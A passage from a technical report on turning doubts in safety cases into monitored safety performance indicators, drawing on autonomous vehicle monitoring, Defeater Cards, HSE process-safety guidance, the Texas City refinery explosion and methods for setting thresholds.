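where E is the evidence and C the claim. Suppose the backup in the taxiing aircraft passes 20 tests without a failure. That result has a probability of about 82% if the backup fails once in 100 cases, and about 36% if it fails once in 20, so it hardly separates the two possibilities. A run of 100 tests without a failure is about 60 times as probable at the lower failure rate, which is strong evidence against a rate of one in 20. But a backup that fails once in 50 cases, twice as often as G2 allows, would still pass all 100 tests about 13% of the time. The team should record this remaining doubt as accepted, which makes it a candidate for monitoring. If the team calls it settled, nobody will look at it again.

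The rule only produces candidates. Some accepted doubts are too trivial to measure, and the team still has to rank the rest and find a metric and a trigger for each. Bloomfield and colleagues also mention that engineers can respond to a flaw in the system by adding a runtime monitor that detects and masks the hazardous condition. The doubt is then whether the monitor works and how often it has to intervene.

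### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

An unwritten assumption cannot be classified until somebody notices it. Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a claim that a newly installed electric light is OK. The argument divides the claim into three parts, for the bulb, the switch and the wiring, and all three are in order. A reviewer then challenges the step that combines them, because each part may work now but fail soon. The author had taken "OK" to mean "OK now". Once the reviewer points this out, the doubt is clearly dormant, and the team can either choose a long-life bulb or watch for failures.

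The taxiing example has a similar gap. Engineers multiply the failure rates as if the failures were independent, but a wet runway can hide the markings and weaken the braking at the same time. This undercutting defeater could be negligible in a dry summer and serious by November. Reviewers who check only the claims and the evidence would miss it, because it concerns the multiplication.

Even a thorough review of the argument will miss some assumptions. For those, the operator has to rely on indicators for broad claims and counts of surprises, which show that something is wrong but not which assumption to correct.

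### Defeater Cards

In June 2026, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, proposed a standard form for recording a defeater. They reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for good documentation, and grouped the form's fields under what, why, who, when, where and how. Several fields correspond closely to the sorting above:

- **Status** records whether the defeater is open, mitigated or residual.
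- **Event/Trigger** names the condition that activates it, such as sensor drift, a software update or an expected change in regulation.
- **Phase/Lifecycle** says when it matters, for example during design or in operation.
- **Monitoring & Mitigation** describes how the team watches for it or reduces it.
- **Residual Risks** lists what remains afterwards.

Under one of the 16 criteria, the card must document monitoring arrangements and triggers for re-evaluation when a defeater is unresolved or still evolving. This is nearly the same as the rule to watch accepted and dormant doubts. Gohar and colleagues add that a team that cannot mitigate a defeater has to monitor for violations and follow up on them.

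The first worked card concerns a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight and combines radar, optical sensors and radio broadcasts from other aircraft to avoid collisions. The safety argument relied on the sensors to back each other up. In glare or partial cloud they sometimes gave conflicting readings, and the drone switched between avoiding an object and ignoring it. This happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The card traces the problem to an assumption that sensor noise is the same in every environment, and to calibration errors that combining the sensors made worse.

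The drone card is marked open, describes the trigger and records a residual risk of missing other aircraft. But its Monitoring & Mitigation field contains only a mitigation, which is to limit the optical sensor's angles to keep it from pointing near the sun. Some drones cannot do this. The card includes no measurement that would show whether the sensors disagree more or less often in service than in the tests. Separate fields for monitoring and mitigation would make this omission obvious.

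The second card, for a DNA logic circuit, has the status "mitigated" but also records that the circuit remains sensitive to temperature and ageing chemicals. Both can change after release, so a team that chose what to monitor by status alone would overlook them.

The evaluation so far consists of these two case studies, which the researchers carried out themselves. They also published twelve more cards from seven systems but have not yet run a user study. The examples show that people who know the form can fill it in for very different systems. It is not yet known whether the form helps other teams find more doubts or watch the right ones.

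Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team leaves out or misclassifies doubts to make its case look stronger. For monitoring, the most damaging version would be to label a dormant doubt as mitigated, because the team would then have no apparent reason to measure it. Gohar and colleagues suggest third-party assessment and automatic searches of logs and failure histories as remedies.

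## How does a doubt become a metric with a trigger?

A team that has listed its accepted and dormant doubts still has to decide what to measure. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) describe a procedure for this in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*. They developed it because they thought engineers mostly chose monitors by judgement or used whatever data was available. Their procedure starts from the safety case, so engineers can trace every monitor back to the part of the argument it protects.

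### The procedure

Before release, engineers go through each element of the safety case, including its evidence, context and assumptions, and ask what foreseeable events in operation would defeat it. They write down each answer as a challenge claim, a defeater phrased as a statement that could become true. For example, they would write "Somebody has changed the vehicle's hardware since release" rather than "Hardware risk", because nobody could check whether "Hardware risk" is true.

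The engineers then name the counter-evidence that would support each challenge, such as a workshop's record of a new camera. In GSN, a dotted arrow runs from the challenge to the element it attacks. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy call the result an operational dialectic argument because it contains reasons against the claims as well as for them. All the challenges are hypothetical at release, but if the counter-evidence for one later appears, that challenge becomes valid and may defeat the element it attacks.

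For each item of counter-evidence, the engineers define a monitor, a criterion and a trigger. The monitor is what the operator observes, the criterion is the property that matters in those observations, and the trigger is the value or event at which the operator concludes that the counter-evidence exists. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy use "monitor" broadly, to include a clerk who checks maintenance records as well as a sensor on the vehicle.

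*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, recommends a similar specification for each monitored condition, but also includes how often the signal must update, what response must follow and by when, and who is responsible for resolving the event. These additions are worth copying because a trigger achieves little if the warning comes too late or nobody is assigned to act on it.

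### Pedestrian detection, worked through

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrate the procedure with a self-driving vehicle on public roads. The top claim in their fragment is that the object detection component satisfies a safety requirement, SR1, whose wording they do not give.

Two lines of argument support the claim. The first, about testing, is that the component passed the relevant tests, that the tests were sufficient for the defined operating context, and that the test platform represented the real vehicle. The second, about development, includes claims that the machine-learning model meets its own requirements, the design decisions were appropriate, the process was rigorous, and the design contains no errors that could contribute to hazards.

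Hawkins and Ryan Conmy derive nine monitoring requirements from this fragment and related parts of the safety case. The last column below is this report's addition. It applies Koopman and Kane's definition of a safety performance indicator (SPI), which requires a measured metric, a threshold and a claim.

| Counter-evidence | What the operator monitors | Trigger | SPI as written? |
|---|---|---|---|
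| Detection performance in service | Pedestrians missed across the fleet, per 1,000 miles | Rate exceeds the rate in the test results by 10% | Almost, but the trigger does not match the claim |
| Observations of the operating context | Light levels, surfaces, colours and similar features of camera images | Images outside the test distribution | No, because it sets no limit on how many |
| Vehicle change reports | Physical changes, such as new sensors or processors | Notification of a modification | No, because it is an event without a metric |
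| Software bug reports | Object detection errors found in operation | Notification of an error | No, for the same reason |
| Incident reports | Incidents related to object detection | Notification of an incident that may be hazardous | No, for the same reason |
| Camera maintenance records | Time since the last calibration | More than 6 months | Yes, if the safety case has a claim about calibration |
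| Camera drift measurements | Rate of drift | Rate exceeds the design assumption | Yes, if engineers restate the assumption as a claim |
| Object detection software update | Software version | An unapproved version is running | Only on a generous reading |
| Lidar error status | Availability of the lidar, a laser-based distance sensor | No output reaches the object detection component | No, because it is an onboard monitor |

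For missed detections, the challenge claim is that performance in operation does not satisfy SR1. The operator counts missed pedestrians across the fleet and compares the rate per 1,000 miles with the rate in testing. Because the component did comfortably better than SR1 requires in testing, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy set the trigger 10% above the test rate, which is still within the requirement.

This is a sensible early warning, but it does not support the challenge as written. A miss rate 11% above the test rate shows that the component performs worse in service than in testing, but does not show that it fails SR1. A team that treated the claim as defeated would be rejecting a true claim. A better derivation would attach the 10% trigger to a separate claim that the test results predict performance in service, and add a second trigger at the limit set by SR1.

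The requirement also doesn't specify how many miles the operator must collect before comparing the rates. Suppose the component missed 10 pedestrians per 1,000 miles in testing and performs equally well in service. It would still have about a 30% chance of exceeding the trigger in any given 1,000 miles. Over 100,000 miles, the chance falls to roughly one in a thousand.

Another doubt is that the operating context differs from the one engineers predicted during development, so the camera images may fall outside the test distribution. To check for this, the operator measures features of the images, such as light levels, and compares them with the test images. This can give a warning before the vehicle fails to detect a person.

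The trigger is imprecise. It could mean one unusually dark image, or one image in twenty for a month. Checking each feature separately would also miss new combinations, such as cobbled streets at dusk if the tests covered cobbled streets and dusk only separately. *CUBICS* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate how well machine-learning components perform in particular situations, adds that it may be uncertain whether a scene counts as rain or night at all. Engineers can still build such checks. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes an automotive system called SMIRK that combines a GSN safety case with a monitor for inputs outside the expected distribution.

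**Changes to the vehicle platform.** If somebody replaces a sensor or processor, the test platform may no longer represent the vehicle. The criterion covers only changes that may affect how the software performs, but the trigger is any notification of a modification, so somebody has to decide which modifications meet the criterion.

The operator also has to receive the notification. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy expect that fleet owners, independent service centres, manufacturers and private owners may all have to supply information, possibly under different national rules. If a garage fits a different camera without reporting it, the operator cannot tell that anything has changed.

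The argument about sound development applies only to the software the engineers developed and assessed. The operator therefore checks which version each vehicle is running, and any unapproved version is a trigger. This check gives a definite answer for a single vehicle immediately, whereas a miss rate takes many miles to measure and remains uncertain.

The trigger again differs from the challenge, which claims that the object detection component has changed since deployment. That claim is also true after an approved update. The trigger ignores approved updates, so it protects the argument only if approval includes checking that the old evidence still applies or producing new evidence. If approval requires only a manager's signature, every vehicle can pass the version check while running untested software.

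### Does it matter whether they are SPIs?

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy mention SPIs as related work but do not present their nine monitors as SPIs. They are looking for anything that would reveal counter-evidence, so their table is broader than a list of SPIs. Only the calibration and drift rows come close to meeting the SPI definition without changes to the trigger.

Engineers could convert most of the others into metrics by counting something. Instead of waiting for notifications of hardware changes, the operator could count the vehicles on the road that have a hardware change no engineer has assessed, and set the threshold at zero. Koopman and Kane allow metrics about how well people follow procedures, so this count would qualify if the safety case claimed that engineers assess every change. It would also be a better check, because the operator would have to inspect vehicles or compare parts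 records instead of relying on garages to report changes.

The lidar check is an onboard monitor, so the matching SPI would compare the lidar failure rate across the fleet with the rate assumed in the design.

Some engineers use the term less strictly. Herd and Heinemann distinguish indicators that update continuously from those that update periodically or after a particular event, such as a major software release. Under that scheme, a version check could be an event-driven indicator. The label matters to a developer that wants to conform to UL 4600, but a vehicle running unapproved software needs attention the same day either way.

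### How a derivation goes wrong

A team can easily go wrong by starting with the logs, because they may not record the failure that the indicator is meant to detect. Suppose a team already records the confidence score of every pedestrian detection and, as its indicator for SR1, requires the average score to stay above 0.9. The team now has a metric, a threshold and a claim, but a pedestrian whom the component misses produces no detection and therefore no score. If the component starts to miss the people who are hardest to see, the average may even rise.

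If the team had started from the challenge claim, it would have seen that it needed a count of missed pedestrians. That count is much harder to obtain because it requires a second source, such as Koopman's vote among sensors or people who review recordings. The team might still have used the confidence scores because it had no practical alternative, but it would have known that they were a substitute and could have recorded the gap as an accepted doubt.

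A metric can also concern the right subject without being evidence for or against the claim. The missed-pedestrian rate has this risk because it counts misses per mile, not per pedestrian. Suppose the test vehicles passed 50 pedestrians per mile in a city centre, and the fleet passes 5 per mile in the suburbs. If the component now misses five times as large a share of pedestrians, the indicator will still improve, because the fleet will record half as many misses per mile.

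Two checks catch many of these errors. The metric should cross its trigger if the challenge claim becomes true, and crossing the trigger should be evidence for the challenge claim. The average confidence score fails the first check, and the 10% trigger on missed pedestrians fails the second when the challenge concerns SR1.

### What people have done with it

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy call their examples simplified. They left case studies by independent engineers and an evaluation of the monitors in operation for future work. They criticise reliance on engineering judgement, but their procedure also needs a lot of it. Somebody has to imagine the challenges, decide which image features are "key", and choose six months as the limit for calibration. The links to the safety case show why each monitor exists, but not whether the list is complete.

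A separate project from the same year came closest to a trial on a real machine. Rees, Casey and colleagues (2023), in *A discussion on the use of Eliminative Argumentation*, derived indicators for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. One of its proton beams stores as much energy as an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots, and the protection system has to extract the particles before they damage the machine. Three safety consultants and a doctoral student built an argument of about 500 nodes and derived 19 indicators from it, 12 lagging and 7 leading. Most came from important claims, residual doubts and parts of the argument the team had left undeveloped.

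One claim was that the system would identify detector failures and report them to the control room. The team derived a limit of less than one unreported critical failure per run from this claim. The derivation is good because the metric counts exactly the event that the claim rules out. Such a metric can be awkward to measure, though, since somebody has to find the unreported failures afterwards from other records.

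CERN's experts considered the indicators reasonable and said that their system for analysing faults already largely covered them. Rees and colleagues take this as confirmation that the indicators are sound. The experts' agreement is only modest support for the approach because it was not independent, as the team had discussed and defined indicators with CERN experts during the project. It also does not show how often the approach finds an indicator that experienced operators have missed, although the discussions did help identify some possible loss events.

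Later papers on automated driving have adapted the idea. In *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance*, Laxman, Jiby and colleagues (2025) cite the dialectic method but prefer eliminative argumentation, which they consider more flexible. They also add a filter in which experts rate, from 0 to 1, how far they accept each bottom-level claim and how much information they have to justify that rating. The team then looks for defeaters only to claims whose uncertainty exceeds a limit, 0.2 in the example, and defines SPIs where resolving the doubt requires field data.

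In their formulas, uncertainty equals 1 minus the experts' confidence in their information, so the filter selects claims that experts know too little about. It would miss a claim that well-informed experts believed to be false, or one that is certainly true today but could become false next year. A team using this filter would need another way to find such dormant doubts.

Their example is a function that helps a vehicle drive through construction zones. Three of the five bottom-level claims exceed the limit, and the analysis produces four SPIs. For the claim that the vehicle first detects an object early enough to avoid it, the SPI is the rate of first detections that leave less than a minimum time to collision. The rate must stay below a threshold called "SPI1 THRESH", but none of the four SPIs' thresholds has a value. By Koopman and Kane's definition, these are templates that will become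 SPIs once somebody fills in the numbers.

Herd and Heinemann do give numbers for a similar function. Their monitor calculates the share of nearby traffic cones that the detector misses in each video frame, and records a violation if that share is half or more. It groups the results into windows of ten frames. They ran the monitor only in simulation, where the software knows the position of every cone.

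The threshold does not follow from the claim that the indicator is supposed to test. In pre-deployment tests, the detector missed 106 of 2,440 cones, or about 4%. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never violate the indicator, and its results would count in favour of the claim under Herd and Heinemann's update rule. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that thresholds may need extensive tuning, but this one first needs a justification based on the safety argument.

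Ratiu and colleagues applied the dialectic method to the argument for using SPIs. They wrote 11 challenge claims and proposed eight monitors for them. One challenge is that warnings from leading indicators may not give teams enough time to respond. The proposed monitor detects when the same indicator is violated again before anyone has finished analysing the previous violation. The derivation is neat because the operator can observe the backlog directly, but validating these monitors is also future work.

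A later paper by Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, *Practical Examples of a New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Cases*, describes "operational claim points", which link arguments about day-to-day operation to the risk arguments engineers made during design. Operators can then concentrate on the parts relevant to them without reading all the design details.

Few safety cases for AI even connect a claim to a field measurement. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that at most 10% linked claims to operational monitoring and governance actions.

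## How does the chemical industry pair leading and lagging indicators?

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy derive monitors from the elements of a safety argument. The chemical industry has an older method that starts from the controls a plant already has. It comes from *Developing process safety indicators* (HSG254), a 2006 guide by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). "Process safety" means preventing fires, explosions and releases of dangerous substances at industrial plants.

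HSE wrote the guide with the Chemical Industries Association, a trade body, after an investigation into a series of incidents at BP's Grangemouth site in Scotland in 2000. HSE thought that too many companies measured only failures, and so learned that a control had decayed only after something went wrong. Often only chance determines whether such a failure is minor or catastrophic. The guide is voluntary, but inspectors may refer to it as an example of good practice.

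### Six steps and two kinds of indicator

HSE uses the term "risk control system" for a part of safety management that deals with a particular risk or activity, such as inspection and maintenance or staff competence. The method has six steps:

1. Appoint someone to lead the work and involve senior managers, who are the main users of the results.
2. Decide which part of the organisation to cover, then list what could go wrong there and the immediate causes.
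3. Identify the risk control systems that prevent these events. For each one, describe what success looks like (the "desired safety outcome") and set a lagging indicator that shows whether the site achieves it.
4. Pick out the critical elements, meaning the activities that the outcome depends on. Set a leading indicator for each, with a tolerance.
5. Collect the data, much of which the company usually has already, and present the results on a single sheet.
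6. Review the results regularly and the choice of indicators every few years.

Steps 3 and 4 produce what HSE calls dual assurance. The lagging indicator counts how often a control failed to deliver its outcome, whether or not anyone was hurt. The leading indicators come from routine checks that people are doing the work the control depends on. Both kinds of indicator track the same control, not the plant as a whole.

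HSE recommends using few indicators, because busy managers soon lose interest in a long list. Its worked example has one lagging indicator and at most two leading ones for each risk control system. HSE suggests finding the critical elements of a system by asking which activities must go right every time, which are likely to deteriorate, and which are done most often.

### Overfill alarms at a storage site

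The worked example is a site that stores liquid chemicals, including gasoline, methanol and sulphuric acid, in two groups of 80 tanks. Ships unload at a nearby jetty, and pipelines carry the cargo to the tanks.

One hazard is that liquid escapes from a tank and catches fire. A possible immediate cause is overfilling, which can happen if staff communicate badly, send the liquid to the wrong tank or rely on faulty instruments. HSE lists four risk control systems against overfilling: staff competence, operating procedures, communication, and instrumentation and alarms.

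The desired outcome for instrumentation and alarms is that they correctly show when conditions exceed safe limits. HSE considers four lagging indicators, including the number of times a tank overfills because a level indicator or alarm failed. It chooses a broader one, the number of safety-critical instruments and alarms that fail to work as designed, "either in use or during testing". This includes the failures that cause these overfills and gives the site more events to count.

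The critical elements are that instruments read correctly, alarms sound at the right point, and staff test and calibrate the equipment and repair faults on time. HSE selects two leading indicators from these: the percentage of functional tests completed on schedule and the percentage of repairs completed on schedule.

A tolerance is the point at which senior managers want to hear about a deviation. HSE says the management team should set it, not the person responsible for the activity, but gives no values for this site. Suppose managers accept 95% of tests on schedule, and the site has 160 overfill alarms that staff should test once a year. Eight tests could then be overdue without the managers hearing about it. The percentage would be the same whether those alarms protected tanks of gasoline or lubricating oil, and whether the tests were a week or a year late. A stricter tolerance for the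 most dangerous tanks would be better.

The lagging indicator has no tolerance, because HSE wants the company to investigate every failure. For the whole site, the method produces 9 lagging and 15 leading indicators.

### Low injury rates at Texas City

Faulty level instruments contributed to the explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City on 23 March 2005. Operators were restarting a distillation tower after maintenance and pumped in flammable liquid for more than three hours without draining any. The level indicator showed the level falling while the tower overfilled, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid shot out of a vent stack, and its vapour ignited. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180.

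The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated the disaster. Its report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), concludes that a very low personal injury rate had given BP a misleading picture of process safety. The rate was the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time employees per year, and BP counted each death the same as an injury.

*Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) explains why a company's injury rate is a poor measure of its explosion risk. Most injuries at work come from falls, vehicles and other hazards that have little to do with the chemical process, so the rate mainly reflects how well the company manages those hazards. Hopkins compares using it for explosion risk to judging an airline's flight safety by how many working days its staff lose to injury. Before the explosion at Texas City, the site's injury rate was a third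 of the industry average.

Measures of process safety looked much worse. Accidental releases of material at the refinery rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. If releases are independent, chance alone would rarely change such a count by more than about 60. Better reporting could also raise it, but CSB found that staff were afraid to report incidents. By the end of 2004, the site had completed only 33% of the actions that followed from its investigations of process safety incidents. In the five years before the disaster, the liquid in the tower rose above the range of its level transmitter in more than three quarters of startups. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look for it in the computer records.

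BP's executives considered intervening further at Texas City but, according to one of its vice-presidents, did not because injury rates had improved. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever". The site's business plan, dated two days before that statement, warned that someone would probably be killed there in the next 12 to 18 months.

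A second inquiry, by the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by James Baker, reached a similar conclusion. It found that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of acceptable process safety, as Izundu reported in the Oil & Gas Journal. The panel also criticised BP for relying on lagging indicators. Hopkins objects that the problem with the injury rate was that it measured the wrong hazards. The count of releases was also a lagging indicator, and it was getting worse. The panel itself recommended that BP adopt another lagging indicator, a combined count of fires, explosions, releases and process-related injuries.

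Hopkins is right about this, but a count for the whole refinery would not have directed anyone to the tower, because the 607 releases a year could have come from any of the site's 30 process units. Records of how often the level in the tower went out of range would have been a more specific warning. HSE's method could have led to such a measure, because its users define what each control is supposed to achieve, although this is easier to see in hindsight.

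### When the two indicators disagree

The table below shows the four combinations of results that a pair of indicators can give. HSE interprets the two mixed combinations, and the interpretations of the other two follow from the same reasoning.

| Leading | Lagging | What it suggests about the control | What it suggests about the indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | It is probably working | Nothing is obviously wrong, but both could be missing the same failure |
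| Poor | Good | It still delivers its outcome, or its failures have not shown yet | The leading indicator may be too far from what matters |
| Good | Poor | It is probably ineffective, even though people carry it out | The leading indicator may record that work was done without showing how well |
| Poor | Poor | People are not operating it as designed, and it is failing | The pair is probably well chosen |

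HSE illustrates the second row with a company that tracks how many staff have completed induction training. If few have completed it but no accidents follow, the company may be measuring the wrong training, since competence in a specific task matters more.

That explanation is sometimes correct, but it is risky to assume it first. A leading indicator should get worse before the lagging one does, so this combination is also what a successful early warning produces, and managers who respond by replacing the indicator lose that warning.

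Another problem with the storage site's alarm indicators is that the lagging indicator improves when staff test fewer alarms, because it counts failures found in testing. Suppose 5% of the 160 alarms are faulty. If staff test them all, they find eight failures. If they test only half, they should find about four and leave another four faulty alarms in service. The leading indicator correctly gets worse, but the lagging indicator improves. Under HSE's rule, the site would then question the leading indicator, even though it is accurate. Dividing the failures found by the number of alarms tested would fix this, since the failure rate would stay at about 5%.

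HSE explains the third row as the company doing the wrong thing, but the records could also be false. CSB found a "check the box" mentality at Texas City, where staff signed off safety requirements that nobody had met. An indicator based on those records would have looked good while the control was barely operating.

### Translation into a safety case

HSE's terms have fairly close equivalents in a safety case.

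| HSG254 | Safety case | Alarm example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk control system and its desired outcome | Claim that a protection works | The alarms correctly show when a tank exceeds its safe limits |
| Lagging indicator | Indicator for that claim | Alarms that fail in use or in testing |
| Critical element | Subclaim | Staff test the alarms on schedule |
| Leading indicator | Indicator for the subclaim | Percentage of tests completed on schedule |
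| Tolerance | Threshold | At least 95% |

The last row is the weakest match because a tolerance marks the point at which managers want to intervene, whereas a safety performance indicator's threshold marks the point at which engineers treat a claim as false. To use the 95% as such a threshold, engineers would have to restate the subclaim as "staff complete at least 95% of tests on schedule" and explain why 95% is enough to support the claim about the alarms.

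Pairing also tests the reasoning that connects subclaims to the claim above them, which separate indicators do not. If every subclaim holds and the claim still fails, that reasoning is wrong. In eliminative argumentation, this means an undercutting defeater has come true. For example, staff may test every alarm on time by sending it an electrical signal but never check whether the float that detects the liquid can move. Alarms with stuck floats would then fail in use despite perfect test records.

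A method that starts from controls has no obvious place for doubts that don't concern a particular control. For example, a safety case would state its assumptions about where people are. At Texas City, everyone who died was in or near temporary trailers, some of them as close as 37 metres to the drum beneath the vent stack. An indicator for the tower's alarms would not have shown that the trailers were there. HSE's list of hazard scenarios might prompt somebody to ask about them, but no step in the method requires the site to record such an assumption and monitor it.

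The method also does not combine the controls into an overall estimate of risk. HSE's example includes a matrix of which controls address which causes, and several controls address overfilling. The matrix does not show how reliable each control has to be, or whether one event could defeat several at once. A tired crew might misread a procedure, send the wrong message and ignore an alarm on the same night, so these failures, like those of the taxiing aircraft on a wet runway, are not independent.

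UK chemical sites in the top tier of the major-hazard regulations must write a safety report, which could supply the missing argument. HSE expects the report to describe the site's risk control systems fully. A team could use HSE's method to choose indicators for each control, then search the report for assumptions that the controls do not cover.

### Are "leading" and "lagging" useful labels?

Hopkins argues that HSE's guide does not use "leading" and "lagging" consistently. He sorts its indicators into three types. For alarms, type A is the percentage of tests that staff complete on schedule, type B is the percentage of alarms that fail a test, and type C is the number of alarms that fail in use.

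The guide always treats type C as lagging, but it treats type B as leading in some places and lagging in others. Under HSE's formal definition, failures found by routine checks belong to leading indicators. The guide follows this definition for inspection and maintenance, where the share of equipment that performs to specification when tested is a leading indicator. In the alarm example, however, it includes test failures in the lagging indicator. The formal definition does not cover type A, although many of HSE's leading indicators are of that type.

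Hopkins concludes that an indicator should measure how well a control works and count events frequent enough to give a meaningful rate, and that it matters little whether the indicator is called leading or lagging. A whole industry can use its death rate, but a single site may go for years without a death and has to count something more common, such as releases. He advises companies to count failures in use where they can, and to move back to earlier events only as far as they must to find enough to count. He writes that if a mining industry doubled its safety audits and its death rate stayed the same, nobody should conclude that safety had improved.

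He also distrusts activity measures that affect pay. A manager whose bonus depends on how many people complete a course can raise that number by shortening the course, without being dishonest. A failure rate is harder to manipulate because someone would have to understate it deliberately.

*Safety Science* published Hopkins's article in a 2009 special issue, alongside responses from academics and practitioners. These respondents disagreed about what the distinction between leading and lagging indicators means, and specialists still do.

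Hopkins makes a good case against sorting indicators into two universal groups, and his three types are clearer. But his advice to move back only as far as necessary could lead a company to drop its activity measures once it has enough failures to count. Managers at the storage site would then see fewer alarm failures without knowing that staff had skipped half the tests. HSE's pairing guards against that, whatever the two indicators are called. In a safety case, the labels add little once each indicator is linked to its claim, since the structure of the argument already shows which claims support which. Neither scheme proves that a leading indicator predicts accidents, which has to be tested with data.

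### Tiers and shared definitions

Other organisations published guidance at about the same time. According to Risktec's *Measuring safety*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) updated its advice in 2008, building on HSE's experience, and the guides take a consistent approach. OECD's *Guidance on Developing Safety Performance Indicators For Industry* has annexes on metrics and targets.

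The oil industry also wanted measures that companies could compare. The Baker panel had recommended that BP work with industry, unions and government on a consensus set of leading and lagging indicators, according to the text reproduced by SafetyNow. The American Petroleum Institute (API) set out a common four-tier scheme in its Recommended Practice 754. Chemical Processing's *Bolster Your Lead Process Safety Metrics* describes Tiers 1 and 2 as clearly defined lagging measures of lost containment, and Tiers 3 and 4 as options for leading measures. Tier 1 covers more serious releases than Tier 2. Tier 3 covers challenges to safety systems, and Tier 4 covers operating discipline and the management system.

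AIChE's *Predict Incidents with Process Safety Performance Indicators* (2016) distinguishes tier-based programmes from barrier-based ones, and HSE's method is closer to barrier-based. A site that follows HSE chooses measures to suit its own controls, so its results are hard to compare with another site's. Tier 1, by contrast, has standard definitions. *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), a guide from the industry's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), lists four criteria for a process safety incident: the process was involved, the event met a reporting threshold, it happened in a relevant location, and the release was acute. Companies that apply the same criteria can compare their rates and pool their data on rare events.

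However, they learn less about particular controls. A release from an overfilled tank and one from a corroded pipe may both count as Tier 1 events, even though they contradict different claims. The Tier 1 threshold, like the UN's reporting thresholds for driverless vehicles, determines which events count but not whether a claim still holds.

The tiers have not settled the argument over which events to call leading and which lagging. If a relief valve opens because the pressure in a vessel is too high, API's scheme treats the event as leading, since the valve may have prevented a serious release. But the controls that should have kept the pressure down failed in use, and Hopkins would put that failure in type C.

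## Where do threshold values come from?

The methods described so far are better at choosing metrics than at setting limits for them. HSE leaves tolerances to a site's managers, and Laxman and colleagues gave no threshold values for their four construction-zone indicators. Engineers can derive a threshold from the evidence by working out how far performance can fall below the test results before a claim fails. They can also start from the total risk that a regulator accepts and allocate a share of it to each scenario or protection.

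### Margin in the evidence

A margin is the difference between the performance shown in the evidence and the worst performance at which the claim still holds. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy rely on a margin when they set the trigger for missed pedestrians 10% above the rate in testing.

Suppose the vehicle missed 10 pedestrians per 1,000 miles in testing and the requirement allows 20. The trigger is then 11. A fleet that misses 11 has used a tenth of its margin but still meets the requirement, so the trigger is a warning level, which shows engineers that performance has moved away from the evidence. The falsification level is 20, above which the safety case's claim that the fleet meets the requirement is false.

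Hawkins and Ryan Conmy blur this distinction. They describe triggers as thresholds beyond which the safety case "can be considered no-longer valid", but they also accept that a vehicle that has crossed one may be well within tolerable risk. The second description fits their example better. Koopman and Kane define an SPI's threshold as the level at which a claim is falsified, so the 10% trigger needs its own claim.

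Taking 10% of the test result also ignores the size of the margin. If the requirement allowed only 10.5 misses per 1,000 miles, the same rule would set the warning above the level at which the claim fails. A team could instead warn when half the margin is gone, at 15 misses in the first case and 10.25 in the second. But an operator would need about 640,000 miles of data to distinguish 10.25 from 10 with reasonable confidence. If the margin is that thin, the team probably has to improve the system, because no threshold will give a useful warning.

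The test result is uncertain too. If the 10 misses per 1,000 miles came from 10,000 miles of testing, the team saw 100 misses, and the true rate could easily be between 8 and 12. A trigger of 11 is inside that range, so the fleet might cross it without any deterioration, because the tests happened to produce fewer misses than the true rate would on average.

Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, calculate falsification levels for individual components. Their example is a battery-powered vehicle that carries materials around a factory, and the hazard is that it stops detecting obstacles while moving. They use a fault tree, a diagram of which combinations of component failures cause the hazard. With the failure rates assumed in the design, the probability of the hazard is 7.36 in 100 million, and the limit is 10 in 100 million. They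 then raise the failure rate of one component at a time until the probability of the hazard reaches the limit.

| Component | Assumed failures per trillion hours | Maximum | Maximum ÷ assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control system | 0.4 | 3.41 | 8.5 |
| Switch from an empty battery to the spare | 3 | 6.02 | 2.0 |
| Wiring from the battery to the control system | 5 | 8.02 | 1.6 |

(Their estimate covers the whole year between tests, while the limit they take from the standard is hourly. This makes the example far stricter than it needs to be but does not affect the method.)

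The top-level claim becomes false if the control system fails more than 8.5 times as often as assumed, or if the wiring fails more than 1.6 times as often. A uniform 10% rule would not account for this difference.

These maximum values are not safe to use together. Any of the three components can cause the hazard on its own, and each maximum uses up the whole gap between 7.36 and 10 in 100 million. If all three components came close to their maximums, the probability of the hazard would be about 15 in 100 million, about 50% above the limit, even though no component had crossed its threshold. To prevent this, engineers have to divide the gap between the components before they set the thresholds.

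At such low rates, field data can hardly confirm the assumption. Even at the maximum rate, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles running day and night would average one control system failure in about 33,000 years, so ten years without one would be almost no evidence for the safety case. A single failure, however, would be strong evidence against it. Jaradat and Punnekkat's monitor also calculates the failure rate at 70% and 90% confidence, so reviewers can see how little the data establish so far.

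### Dividing a risk budget

The budget approach starts at the top of the argument with an acceptable probability of failure, which somebody has to choose. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want a public authority to choose it, because they regard the choice as a value judgment, separate from the engineering work of checking whether a system meets the threshold. They point out that aviation has such thresholds (a function as critical as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours), but the EU AI Act and other major AI frameworks do not.

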